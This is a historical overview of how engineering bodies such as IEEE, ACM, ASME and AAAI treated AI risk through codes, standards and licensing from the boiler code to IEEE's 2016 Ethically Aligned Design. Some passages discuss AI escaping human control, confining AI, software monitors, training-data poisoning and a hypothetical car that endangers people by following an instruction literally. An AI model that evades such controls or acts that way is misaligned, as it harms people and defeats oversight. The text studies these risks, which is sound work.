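# How professional engineering bodies came to codify AI risk

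## What professional engineering bodies are and what power they have

A professional engineering body is an organisation of engineers or computing practitioners that sets expectations for its members' work. The oldest date from the age of steam, and most of what these bodies publish still concerns subjects such as welds, wiring and network protocols. Between 2000 and 2026, several moved from scepticism or silence about advanced AI to addressing its risks through codes of ethics, technical standards and calls for licensed AI professionals. Whether this work changes how companies build AI depends on what the bodies can make people do, which varies considerably between types of body.

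### The kinds of body

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) are voluntary membership societies that began in the United States and now have members around the world. Members agree to follow a code of ethics, and the society can expel someone who breaks it, but an expelled programmer can keep working.

BCS, formerly the British Computer Society, is a chartered institute, which means it holds a royal charter and can award professional titles. In a sidebar to Speed's *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (1999), the consultant Trevor Burridge described the British system. Members with enough education, training and experience could enter the register of the Engineering Council, the umbrella body for British engineering, and call themselves Chartered Engineers. Those who breached the code of conduct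 could lose their place on the register. But Burridge's impression was that only a small minority of British software developers joined any institute, mainly because employers did not ask for it, so the threat of losing the title had little force.

Engineering academies, such as the US National Academy of Engineering and the UK Royal Academy of Engineering, elect leading engineers as members and advise governments. Their influence comes from their reports and reputation, and they cannot stop anyone from practising.

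Licensing boards do have that power, because they are government bodies. Licensing laws allow only approved people to do certain work, and a board can withdraw a person's licence. The United States has 54 boards that license engineers, according to *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States* (2021), a history from the Texas Section of the American Society of Civil Engineers.

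Formal standards organisations publish technical standards, which set out what a product or process must do to conform. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work worldwide through national member bodies, and CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. IEEE, a membership society, also belongs in this group because it runs a large standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA).

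### How IEEE makes a standard

The procedure is slow and rather formal. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, a standards committee must submit a project authorisation request within six months of first deciding to start work. The NesCom committee reviews the request and advises the IEEE SA Standards Board, which decides whether to approve it. Minutes from IEEE SA (2025) include, for example, a recommendation to approve changes to a project on management platforms for specialised large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. An approved project has up to four years to finish, though the board can grant extensions.

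A working group then drafts the text. Its meetings are open to anyone interested, and participants must disclose who employs them. When the draft is ready, IEEE SA invites people to join a balloting group. Anyone with an interest in the subject can join by paying a fee, but no interest category, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the group. The first ballot lasts at least 30 days. A 60-day public review opens at the same time, when outsiders can comment but not vote.

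A draft passes the ballot only if at least 75% of the group return a ballot, fewer than 30% of the returned ballots are abstentions, and at least 75% of those voting for or against approve. A vote against counts toward the approval rate only if the voter attaches comments. The drafters must respond to every comment and send substantive changes and unresolved objections back to the group for another round. According to IEEE SA, a second committee, RevCom, then considers whether the drafters followed the procedure and reached consensus. The Standards Board makes the final decision.

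No interest category can pass a standard alone, but a category that fills its whole third of the group and votes no together can block one, because approval can then reach only about 67% if everybody votes.

IEEE is a private non-profit organisation, and a company that ignores an IEEE standard breaks no law. Many companies follow IEEE standards anyway because doing so is profitable. If a laptop maker departed from IEEE's Wi-Fi standard, its laptops could not connect to ordinary Wi-Fi networks. Standards on safety or ethics mostly lack this built-in incentive, so companies need some other reason to follow them.

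### Four ways a voluntary rule comes to bind

A contract can make a standard binding, since a customer, lender or insurer may insist on it as a condition of doing business. According to Boiler Connection's *ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Overview*, a trade guide, insurers routinely require compliance with NFPA 85, a fire-safety code for large boilers, as a condition of cover, even where the government has not adopted it.

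A legislature or agency can also write a standard into law by name. Alabama's boiler rules name the 2017 edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler code, according to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. The drawback of naming an edition is that the law stays the same when engineers revise the standard. Officials must then amend the rules to catch up, as they proposed in a report to the Wisconsin Legislature.

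Conformity assessment means checking that a product or organisation meets a standard, and it is called certification when an outsider does the checking. Once enough buyers demand a certificate, sellers have little choice but to get one. ASME accredits companies that make pressure equipment to its code. According to ASME, more than a quarter of these companies were outside the United States and Canada at the start of this century. They presumably sought accreditation because their customers wanted it.

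Finally, professional bodies can influence negligence cases through the standards they publish. The court has to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard can serve as evidence of what careful people in the field do. This influence has been more limited in software than in most engineering. Knight and Leveson (2002), in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, reported that US courts had consistently refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers because software engineering was not a licensed profession. Those claims concerned the professional liability of individuals, which is separate from a company's liability for a defective product.

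### The boiler code

ASME's boiler code went further down these routes than almost any other engineering standard, and it began as a response to deadly boiler explosions. *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, published in Scientific American in March 1881, cited an insurer's count of 170 explosions in the United States the previous year, which killed 259 people and injured 555.

ASME issued a code for testing boilers in 1884. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company developed its own standards in 1888, and the boiler makers' trade association adopted them a year later, according to the timeline in Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. These rules were all voluntary, and boiler explosions continued.

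On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The roof and all four floors collapsed onto the workers, and the wreckage burned (City of Brockton, *The Grover Disaster*, 2018). ASME's *140 Years and Counting*, which misdates the explosion to 10 March, reports 58 people killed and 117 injured. A manager at the Hartford company found no carelessness in the handling of the boiler and blamed a defect that was "impossible to discover" (quoted in J.F. Ahern, *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel*, 2015). If the manager was right, more careful handling would have saved nobody, and the remedy had to lie in how people built boilers.

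After another explosion at Lynn in 1906, the governor of Massachusetts demanded action. The state set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules and passed a boiler act over manufacturers' objections to "needless government interference". J.F. Ahern dates the act to 1907, while an ASME chronology gives 1909. The board published its rules in 1908.

Ohio took longer. Steam engineers there had pressed for an inspection law for years, and two bills had recently failed. Then, in May 1910, boilers exploded at a Canton tin-plate works and killed at least fifteen people. The following year, the legislature passed a law requiring annual inspections. By then, according to Farm Collector, people were complaining that Ohio had become a dumping ground for old boilers that other states no longer allowed. Sellers had reportedly repainted and tarred them to make them look safe.

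State laws created a new problem for manufacturers because each state could set its own rules. One campaigner for uniform laws described a boiler that carried twenty-two official stamps. In 1911 ASME's president, Edward Meier, who also ran a boiler company, proposed a single code. ASME records that a former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the committee that wrote it. The other members included two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer and two professors. Many people in the trade still disliked the idea, and some makers objected to limits on steam pressure. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes how John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer, accused the society of underhanded dealing and of trying to sabotage his company.

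ASME published the code's 1914 edition in 1915, in 114 pages. The code had no legal force until states adopted it. In December 1919 seven chief inspectors founded the National Board. Its own history quotes one of them, Carl Myers, who called the board "the enforcement body of the ASME Boiler Code Committee". The National Board's *Tabulation of ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Codes* (2024) lists 49 states that require at least one section of the code by law, and its entry for Idaho is blank.

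Engineers supplied the content of the rules, and governments made them legally binding. The two states that acted early did so only after people had died. Some manufacturers fought regulation, while others helped write the national code, probably because one set of rules was easier to follow than twenty-two.

### Why software is different

Software engineers have mostly stayed outside this system, and the Texas licensing law shows why. The state created its engineering board in 1937, after an explosion at a school in New London killed nearly 300 students and teachers. In 1965 the legislature exempted employees of private industry from the licensing law. Industry was the main group asking for the change, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors.

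In June 1998 the Texas board recognised software engineering as a discipline. There was no exam, so applicants needed sixteen years of engineering experience, or twelve with an accredited engineering degree. They also needed nine references, five of them from licensed engineers. The board's former executive director, Speed, argued that people who write software for machinery, power systems and the like were already practising engineering in the legal sense. Texas licensed the first applicant, Don Bagert, in 1998, and Wittliff (2012), in *Finally, a PE Path for Software Engineers*, counted more than 60 others licensed by experience after him.

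The board had also asked ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, IEEE's computing branch, to help define what a licensing exam should test. ACM refused, and in May 1999 its governing council declared licensing "premature" and unlikely to fix the problems of software quality. In June 2000 it pulled out of its joint committee with the Computer Society because it thought the committee had become a way to advance licensing. *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* (White and Simons, 2002) gave two main reasons for opposing licensing. The first was that candidates would have to study subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which have little to do with software. The second was that the public would read a licence as a promise that its holder could produce reliable systems, and the field did not know enough to make that promise.

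John Knight and Nancy Leveson chaired the ACM task force that considered licensing the people who write safety-critical software and unanimously opposed it. Some of its objections were practical, such as the three years it usually took to update an exam. The strongest was that almost every state exempted people who worked for a company, so Knight and Leveson concluded that virtually everyone who wrote safety-critical software would escape the requirement. Even in older fields, only about 40% of civil engineers and 10% of electrical engineers held a licence in 2001.

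Supporters of licensing continued without ACM. The IEEE Computer Society worked with IEEE-USA, the Texas board and the National Society of Professional Engineers to develop a national software engineering exam (NSPE, 2018), and ten state boards wrote in support of it, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. NCEES, the council that runs US engineering exams, first offered it in 2013 and dropped it after April 2019. The first five sittings drew a total of 81 candidates. One undated set of NCEES results lists 16 first-time takers for the software exam and 1,608 for electrical power.

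Those numbers don't measure the exam's quality. Candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam, and IEEE-USA InSight pointed out that many competent software engineers had no background for it. Few of them needed the licence to work.

*The Texas Engineering Practice Act* still contains the exemption. It covers a company's research, development and design of its own products, and the definition of products expressly includes computer software. On a plain reading, the exemption includes the staff of a company that trains AI models and sells access to them. However, the same section lets the Texas board require a licensed engineer to design and seal certain products if public safety makes that necessary.

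### Which risk a rule is about

Even a binding rule helps only against the danger it addresses, and "AI risk" can refer to different dangers. Near-term harms are damage from AI already in use, such as biased hiring decisions, loss of privacy, and injuries from unsafe automated vehicles. Catastrophic risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass harm, either because somebody misuses it or people lose control of it.

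A professional body can write detailed rules about near-term harms and none about catastrophic risks. A company might document every source of bias in its model, conform fully to a standard on bias, and learn nothing about whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Some measures, such as a dependable way to shut a system down, are useful for both, but conformity with a rule on near-term harms is poor evidence of protection against catastrophe.

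Engineers' usual way of working also favours near-term harms. The boiler code followed decades of explosions that insurers had counted and experts had examined. There is no such record for catastrophic AI risk, and engineers disagree about how likely it is. Standards can still address rare disasters. ASME's code once ran to 28 books, twelve of them on nuclear power plant components, where the purpose is to prevent accidents that almost never happen. But engineers could calculate the stress on a steel vessel and test the vessel before anyone relied on it. Researchers have not agreed on a comparable way to assess the chance that people lose control of an advanced AI system.

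## 2000 to 2014: scepticism about superintelligence, early work on robots

### Bill Joy's warning and the reply

Engineers were arguing about machines that escape human control long before anyone could build one. In April 2000, the magazine Wired published Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had helped create the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so readers could hardly attribute the essay to a dislike of computers.

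Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so that one robot or microbe could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Building them would also require knowledge but not rare materials or large factories, so Joy thought small groups could cause destruction that had once required a state. Joy expected the computers of 2030 to be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which seemed enough to run an intelligent robot. Once such a robot existed, Joy thought it would be a small step to robots that made evolved copies of themselves.

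Joy quoted a passage in which people hand one decision after another to machines, because the machines decide better, until, without anyone intending it, they depend on the machines too heavily to switch them off. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people, wrote the passage, and Joy admitted with some discomfort that the reasoning had merit.

Joy considered building shields against these technologies but concluded that the shields would be at least as dangerous. That left "relinquishment", meaning that people would agree not to develop the most dangerous technologies and would even stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, on the model of the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. In an early call for a professional code aimed at catastrophic risk, Joy argued that verifying companies' compliance would require scientists and engineers to adopt a strong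 code of ethical conduct, similar to the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle when necessary.

John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, answered Joy the same month in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They thought Joy had looked at technology alone and ignored the social forces that restrain it. Forecasters in the 1950s had promised a nuclear plant in every home, but protesters, regulators and treaties then greatly slowed the industry. Genetically modified crops had seemed just as unstoppable until consumers boycotted them. They also thought that even a mistaken warning could be useful, because people who heard it might act to prevent the disaster.

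Brown and Duguid also doubted that robots posed much of a threat. They wrote that robots could not learn "in any significant way" and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language, common sense and social skills of a five-year-old. In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they added an objection that bears directly on codes of ethics. If the threat was as large as Joy believed, individual scientists refusing to do dangerous work looked like a weak defence, and new technologies might need new institutions.

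Each side made a poor forecast. Joy thought the breakthrough to self-copying molecular machines was likely within 20 years, but nobody has built them. Brown and Duguid's remark about learning now looks even more mistaken, since today's AI systems get most of their abilities by learning from data. Their point about social control is harder to judge. Nuclear plants are expensive and easy to find, while ideas, as Joy warned, can be copied freely. Advanced AI shares some features with both. Training the most capable models takes large data centres that a government can locate, but once a developer releases a finished model, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy.

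Neither side spoke for a professional body. ACM's code of ethics, adopted in 1992, already included a general duty to avoid harm, but Joy instead raised the matter at Aspen Institute events and proposed it to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

### IEEE Spectrum on the singularity

In June 2008 IEEE's magazine, IEEE Spectrum, published a special report on "the singularity". The word refers to what might follow once engineers build a computer more intelligent than people. That computer would design a better one, and so on, until progress became too fast for anyone to foresee the result. Some enthusiasts, most famously the inventor Ray Kurzweil, also expected to upload their minds into computers and live indefinitely.

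Glenn Zorpette introduced the issue with *Waiting for the Rapture*, a sceptical essay in IEEE Spectrum that mainly criticised predictions of immortality. He wrote that the people who made them had a flawed grasp of neuroscience and had picked a timetable "so conveniently short it offers themselves hope of life everlasting". But he did think intelligent machines were possible. He regarded the brain as a very odd computer and thought engineers would eventually recreate all its functions, including consciousness, though he didn't expect this within 25 years. He acknowledged that some versions of the singularity left out eternal life, but said little about them.

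In Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008), a condensed text of the special report, the science writer John Horgan covered the neuroscience. Enthusiasts calculated that if a brain has a quadrillion connections, each handling about ten signals a second, it performs ten quadrillion operations a second, and that supercomputers would pass that figure within a decade. Horgan objected that speed is useless without the right software, and that nobody knew the code in which neurons represent information. The neurobiologist Steven Rose told him that the calculation was probably wrong because the brain may also compute through genes and hormones. Uploading faced a further obstacle because the only precise way to read neurons was to put electrodes through holes in the skull.

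In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt, attacked the habit of extending trend lines. He argued that his grandmother, born in the 1880s, had seen far more important inventions than he had, including electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics. Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, described one industry, which had spent vast sums to keep it true and still expected to hit physical limits. Nordmann gave the example of brain implants, which let people send 2 bits a minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that the devices would match speech by 2020, ignoring the exhausting concentration that each bit required. He also objected on moral grounds that fantasies about the future drew attention away from problems that technology was already causing.

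Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist, was more sympathetic. He believed that people are machines and that engineers would one day build artificial general intelligence (AGI), though probably not before 2030. It would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Developing these abilities might take ten years or a hundred. He expected AGI to emerge over many generations of machines, not in a sudden leap.

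The economist Robin Hanson contributed a piece on how such machines would affect the economy. Zorpette described it as an account of capitalism and technology driving each other toward a society for which "weird" was too mild a word. Another contributor borrowed Hanson's image of a shoreline separating tasks machines can do from those only people can do. The land, representing the human-only tasks, had shrunk from a continent to an archipelago by the end of the twentieth century, and the question was whether any such tasks would remain.

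The editors gave the last word to Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist whose 1993 essay had launched the modern singularity movement. Asked whether computers would ever be as smart as people, he answered, roughly, "yes, but only briefly". He conceded that using trends as outright forecasts invites embarrassment, but stood by an old prediction that he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030, barring some catastrophe. It might come through AI, through drugs and implants that improved human brains, or through networks of people and computers that together became more than human.

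The contributors said little about whether people could control such machines. Zorpette mentioned in one sentence that science-fiction writers had imagined humans as prey. Brooks addressed the question directly, but in only a few lines. He thought machines would not take over because people would put the same technology into their own heads and bodies and stay ahead. Horgan and Nordmann were arguing about whether the singularity would happen, and they hardly considered what anyone should do if it did.

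### How the 2008 objections have fared

The contributors were right about uploading. Nobody has transferred a mind to a computer, and Horgan's reasons for doubting it still hold.

They did much worse on machine intelligence. By late 2026 AI had proved famous mathematical conjectures that had gone unproved for generations. AI agents could complete programming jobs that would take an expert a day or more, and they wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who commented for the special report, had doubted that the singularity would come in the next couple of centuries. Vinge's date no longer looks absurd, although the runaway process he described has not happened.

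Horgan's argument failed here because it assumed that engineers had to understand the brain before they could match it. Developers instead train large networks on enormous amounts of text, images and other data, and the networks acquire abilities that nobody programmed or copied from neuroscience. In the same issue, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed testing a computer for consciousness by showing it a picture and asking for a concise description of what was happening in it. They wrote that no program came close to passing. Current models routinely describe pictures, although this hardly settles whether they are conscious.

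Brooks's predictions were partly right. AI improved generation by generation, as he expected, and of his four benchmarks, robots are probably furthest from meeting the one for manual dexterity. But the most capable systems have no bodies, and people have not merged with them. Machines have improved much faster than brain implants, so the only reason Brooks gave for not worrying about a takeover no longer holds.

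Nordmann's warning about trend lines was logically sound, and chips did run into physical difficulties. But companies kept improving AI by buying far more chips and finding better training methods, so doubts about Moore's law turned out to be a poor guide to AI progress.

The special report's larger mistake was to judge several claims together. The claim that people could become immortal by uploading their minds was the easiest to ridicule, but ridiculing it did not show that machines would stay less capable than people or do what people wanted.

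### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society for AI researchers. It does not license or discipline practitioners, but it is a useful comparison because it asked specialists directly about loss of control. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 people, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell, and leading figures in the field such as Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden.

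After months of email and phone calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, during a moratorium on the research. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, welcomed the association but said the situations were very different. The biologists had suddenly gained the power to alter genes, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

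One subgroup considered the "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The panel was sceptical about this and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". It suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report included almost none of that explanation. It gave no probabilities and no technical argument that people would keep control. The closest it came to a reason was that the field was moving slowly, which could change.

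The panel thought the risk was small but could not prove it. Members agreed that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the range of behaviour of complex systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted researchers to define the intelligence explosion properly and work out how likely its different forms were.

The panel was more worried about misuse. Another subgroup imagined malicious software that learned about individuals over a long period and then secretly acted against them. The members knew of no such case in 2009 but recommended defensive research before any evidence of crime appeared. They also wanted AI systems that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. A third subgroup asked who would be liable when an autonomous system did something damaging that nobody had foreseen, and what it would mean for machines to imitate feelings they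 did not have.

A publisher reprinted the panel's report in 2012, still titled *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). In Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz traced the long-running study of that name back to the panel.

### Rules for ordinary robots

Meanwhile, other engineers were working on the robots they expected to build soon. In January 2004 the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio's school of robotics organised the first international symposium on "roboethics" in Sanremo. The participants proposed a permanent committee, and IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society set one up that year, though it had no power to compel roboticists to do anything. According to *The Birth of Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2005), its members were Paolo Dario, Ronald Arkin and Kazuo Tanie, and its job was to promote discussion and help develop shared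 tools for handling ethical problems.

Joy's essay did reach IEEE by this route. Veruggio presented his paper at a workshop that the committee ran in Barcelona, and he listed the essay among the "apocalyptic" alarms that had started the debate. He predicted that people would soon live alongside an alien intelligence, but he proposed studying more immediate subjects, such as lost jobs, robotic surgery, the cost of patented machines, weapons and legal responsibility.

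Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist at the Sanremo symposium, sorted the participants by their attitudes. Some regarded their work as purely technical and felt no moral responsibility for it. Others asked how robots ought to treat people, for example when caring for the elderly. Those with the longest view asked whether robotics was widening the gap between rich and poor countries. Even the long-term questions in Cerqui's scheme were about fairness and did not include loss of control.

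In early 2006, the European Robotics Research Network (EURON) funded a follow-up workshop in Genoa, which led to Veruggio's 42-page *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006). Veruggio and Operto explained in *The Roboethics Roadmap* that they knew of the argument that robots might one day be moral agents, but had decided to limit the scope to the people who design, make and use robots. That choice suited a professional audience, because engineers can hold one another to rules but cannot yet do the same with robots. However, it produced few firm rules. Veruggio wrote in *Model behaviour*, an article for The Engineer, that the field was still identifying the real questions.

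The problem of control did eventually come up, on a small scale. Writing about household robots in *Roboethics*, Veruggio (2010) pointed out theoretical as well as practical limits on how well anyone could explain, predict and control a robot that learns. The AAAI panel addressed much the same difficulty when it called for research on verifying complex systems.

In Britain, the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Autonomous Systems* appeared in August 2009, the same month as the AAAI panel's interim report. It recorded a roundtable commissioned by the academy's ethics working group, which included people from the British Computer Society and the Engineering Council. The participants defined an autonomous system as one that adapts, learns and makes "decisions", unlike a lift, which carries out a fixed function. They focused on driverless vehicles and homes that monitor old or ill people.

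The greatest concern was liability. If a driverless vehicle killed someone, the designer, the manufacturer, the programmer or the user might be responsible, and the law did not make clear which. The problem was worse for machines that learned. A surgeon is normally responsible for an operation, but when a surgical robot has changed its behaviour through experience, no single person causes its errors. The academy said this problem had already held back adaptive surgical robots. It also asked who would certify autonomous systems. Driverless cars were already impossible to insure, and the academy warned that insurers might refuse to cover autonomous systems without a formal certification process.

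These questions were practical because autonomous machines had neither the insurance nor the certification that had helped make the boiler code binding. The report mostly raised questions and did not say what a certificate should require. It did urge the government to prepare regulation in good time, and it reminded engineers of their duty to identify, evaluate and, where possible, quantify risks.

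The participants also asked whether engineers should ever build a system that a human operator cannot shut down. They saw arguments on both sides, since a panicking operator might override a machine that was about to do the right thing. The academy was thinking of vehicles and surgical robots, where an override could cause harm as well as prevent it. Someone worried about catastrophic risk would see the question very differently, because the ability to shut a system down would be one of the last protections left.

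Some of the academy's concerns have become more pressing since 2009. It warned that artificial companions could manipulate vulnerable people, who might even believe they were talking to a person. Such companions were mostly crude then, but today's chatbots can hold long and convincing conversations. The academy also complained that developers were building these products with little ethical research, and one could easily make the same complaint today. Its later reports on AI were more detailed.

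### Safety engineering for machines smarter than people

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox, an associate of the Singularity Institute, tried to bring the two lines of work together. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* expanded their 2011 conference paper for the philosophy journal Topoi. They complained that most writing on machine ethics was about which moral theory to program into a robot, and that it ignored machines more intelligent than people. They argued that rules would not restrain such a machine, because it could find a way around them, and that punishment would not either, because it works only on those weak enough to fear it. They thought the machine had to want what people value instead.

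Yampolskiy and Fox proposed a new field, "AI safety engineering", whose central problem was how to keep a system safe through thousands of generations of redesigning itself. Ideally, each generation would prove that its upgrade was safe before making it. They acknowledged that more complex designs contain more errors, and that one bug could void the guarantee. They also noted that Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits what a consistent formal system can prove about its own soundness, might make the required proofs impossible.

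As a stopgap, they suggested confining the AI and asking it only "safe questions". For example, a scientist with two possible cancer treatments, each needing three years of work to test, could ask the AI which to try first. A wrong answer would waste three years, but it could not introduce a dangerous invention, because a human had devised both treatments. They still expected any confinement to fail eventually against a much more intelligent system.

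They also wanted boards of experts to review AI research before it began, as universities already did for medical experiments. A board would allow narrow work, such as spellchecking, and could supervise, limit or ban projects that might lead to AGI. They considered AGI research without careful safety design unethical. They cited the 1975 Asilomar meeting as evidence that scientists can restrain themselves. Horvitz and Selman had cited the same meeting mainly to contrast it with their own situation.

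Yampolskiy and Fox's proposal borrowed engineering's aims more than its methods. They had no system to test, so they relied on mathematical proof, while explaining why it might be unobtainable. The review boards they suggested would also have had trouble with language models, which grew out of research on predicting text. A board at the time would probably have classed that research with spellchecking, and the models became general only as developers made them larger. Still, Yampolskiy and Fox, neither of whom was writing on behalf of a professional body, had asked for research on the safety of superintelligence before anyone knew how to build it, and had suggested an institution to enforce some caution.

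### Whether this was dismissal

Much of what IEEE Spectrum printed about superintelligence can fairly be called dismissive, but the magazine's contributors were speaking for themselves, not for IEEE. Gordon Moore, who received the IEEE Medal of Honor that year, told the magazine that he was a sceptic and didn't know why he felt that way. Gordon Bell, a computer designer, basically supported the idea.

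The AAAI panel came closest to an institutional judgement, since the society's president had commissioned it. But it was a panel within a society of researchers, its report was interim, and it called for more work as well as expressing doubts.

The roboethics committee and the Royal Academy of Engineering mostly left superintelligence out. This omission is weak evidence of what their members believed, because an engineer might have thought that superintelligent machines were impossible, or centuries away, or not yet a subject on which a committee could write useful guidance. Driverless cars, by contrast, already existed in prototype, and somebody had to work out who would pay when one crashed.

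## 2015 to 2019: IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design and its chapter on superintelligence

### The open letter of January 2015

Both chairs of the AAAI panel signed a public letter asking for more research on how to make AI do what people want, less than six years after the panel's reassuring report. The letter followed a private conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, two organisations concerned with threats to human survival, ran the conference. Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype and of both organisations, paid for it, according to CRASSH's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

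More than 70 people had signed the open letter by 11 January (CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015)). Four days later Elon Musk, who had attended the conference, promised $10 million for research grants, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. AAAI reprinted the letter that winter in its AI Magazine as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and by then nearly 7,000 people had signed.

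The signatories asked only that researchers try to make AI beneficial as well as more capable. They reasoned that AI was progressing steadily and would probably affect society more and more. They attached a list of research topics, ranging from economics and law to computer security, and cited the AAAI panel as a forerunner. The letter did not mention superintelligence or extinction, and the closest it came was a reference to "potential pitfalls".

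The mild wording probably helped attract a wide range of signatories. They included the founders of DeepMind and the leading researchers on neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for years, also signed, along with Vernor Vinge, Roman Yampolskiy and Moshe Vardi, the editor of ACM's magazine. Someone who worried only about faulty driverless cars could agree with every word, so a signature is weak evidence that the person took catastrophic risk seriously. But after January 2015 it was harder to dismiss AI safety as a subject for outsiders.

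### What Dietterich and Horvitz accepted

Later in January, Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president, and Eric Horvitz, who had convened its panel, gave their own views in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015). They were responding to the famous people who were calling AI a threat to humanity. In October, ACM's magazine, Communications of the ACM, published a later version, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, as a "Viewpoint". This was an opinion article and did not commit ACM or AAAI to anything.

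Dietterich and Horvitz urged computer scientists to concentrate on five near-term risks. One was ordinary bugs. Engineers carefully test the software in autopilots and spacecraft, and the two wanted the same for AI, although they admitted that it was hard to guarantee how a system that had learned from data would behave. They suggested adding a second layer of software to monitor the first and intervene if it departed from its designers' intentions. They also worried about cyberattacks, since an attacker who tampered with the training data could change a system's behaviour.

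Dietterich and Horvitz named another risk after the Sorcerer's Apprentice. In their example, a passenger tells a driverless car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car follows the instruction exactly, driving at 125 mph and endangering everyone nearby. They wrote that many stories about runaway superintelligence were variations on this theme. They wanted AI systems to work out what people mean, and to stop and ask when unsure.

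The remaining risks concerned shared control and the economy. A pilot who suddenly takes over from an autopilot may not understand what the aircraft is doing, and such misunderstandings had contributed to airline accidents. Automation also seemed at least partly responsible for the widening gap between output per person and median wages.

Dietterich and Horvitz remained doubtful about an intelligence explosion. They wrote that nobody had studied the idea formally, but that it conflicted with what computer scientists knew about computational complexity, meaning how much computing a problem requires as it gets larger. This argument is weaker than it looks, because complexity limits people as well as machines, and nothing in the theory puts the limit at human ability. A system might improve itself far beyond people before reaching a limit. Dietterich and Horvitz partly conceded this, since they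 thought self-design might still produce "significant jumps in competencies".

They judged the risk of losing control of AI "to be very small and far in the future". But they described one version that needed no superintelligence. Even a fairly stupid autonomous system could do great damage if someone gave it access, without careful supervision, to weapons, financial markets or equipment for making biologically active molecules.

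Horvitz's view of the probability had changed little since 2009, but his recommendations had changed more. The panel had suggested reassuring the public. Now he and Dietterich asked for deeper study of how people might lose control of AI, even temporarily, and wanted computer scientists to adopt safety practices if the study found a significant risk.

### The IEEE Global Initiative

IEEE launched its Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems in early 2016. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol who co-chaired one of its committees, was delighted. In *Ethically Aligned Design*, Winfield (2016) pointed out that most earlier efforts on AI ethics had been national, whereas IEEE had members and influence around the world. He was also pleased that the initiative belonged to the IEEE Standards Association, which had produced the Wi-Fi standard.

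Raja Chatila, a French roboticist and former president of IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society, chaired the initiative. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a British barrister and part-time judge, was vice-chair, and John C. Havens, a writer on technology and wellbeing, was executive director. The initiative later called Eileen Lach, IEEE's general counsel, a "strong catalyst" for its creation. Ronald Arkin, a member of the roboethics committee that IEEE roboticists had set up in 2004, sat on the executive committee.

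According to IEEE, the initiative's two main products were a long document on ethical design and proposals for new technical standards. IEEE published the first version of the document, *Ethically Aligned Design*, on 13 December 2016. More than a hundred people contributed to it, including academics, lawyers, officials and company staff, mostly from North America and Europe. Eight committees each wrote a section. Besides superintelligence, the sections covered general principles, human values in machines, design methods, personal data, autonomous weapons, economics and law.

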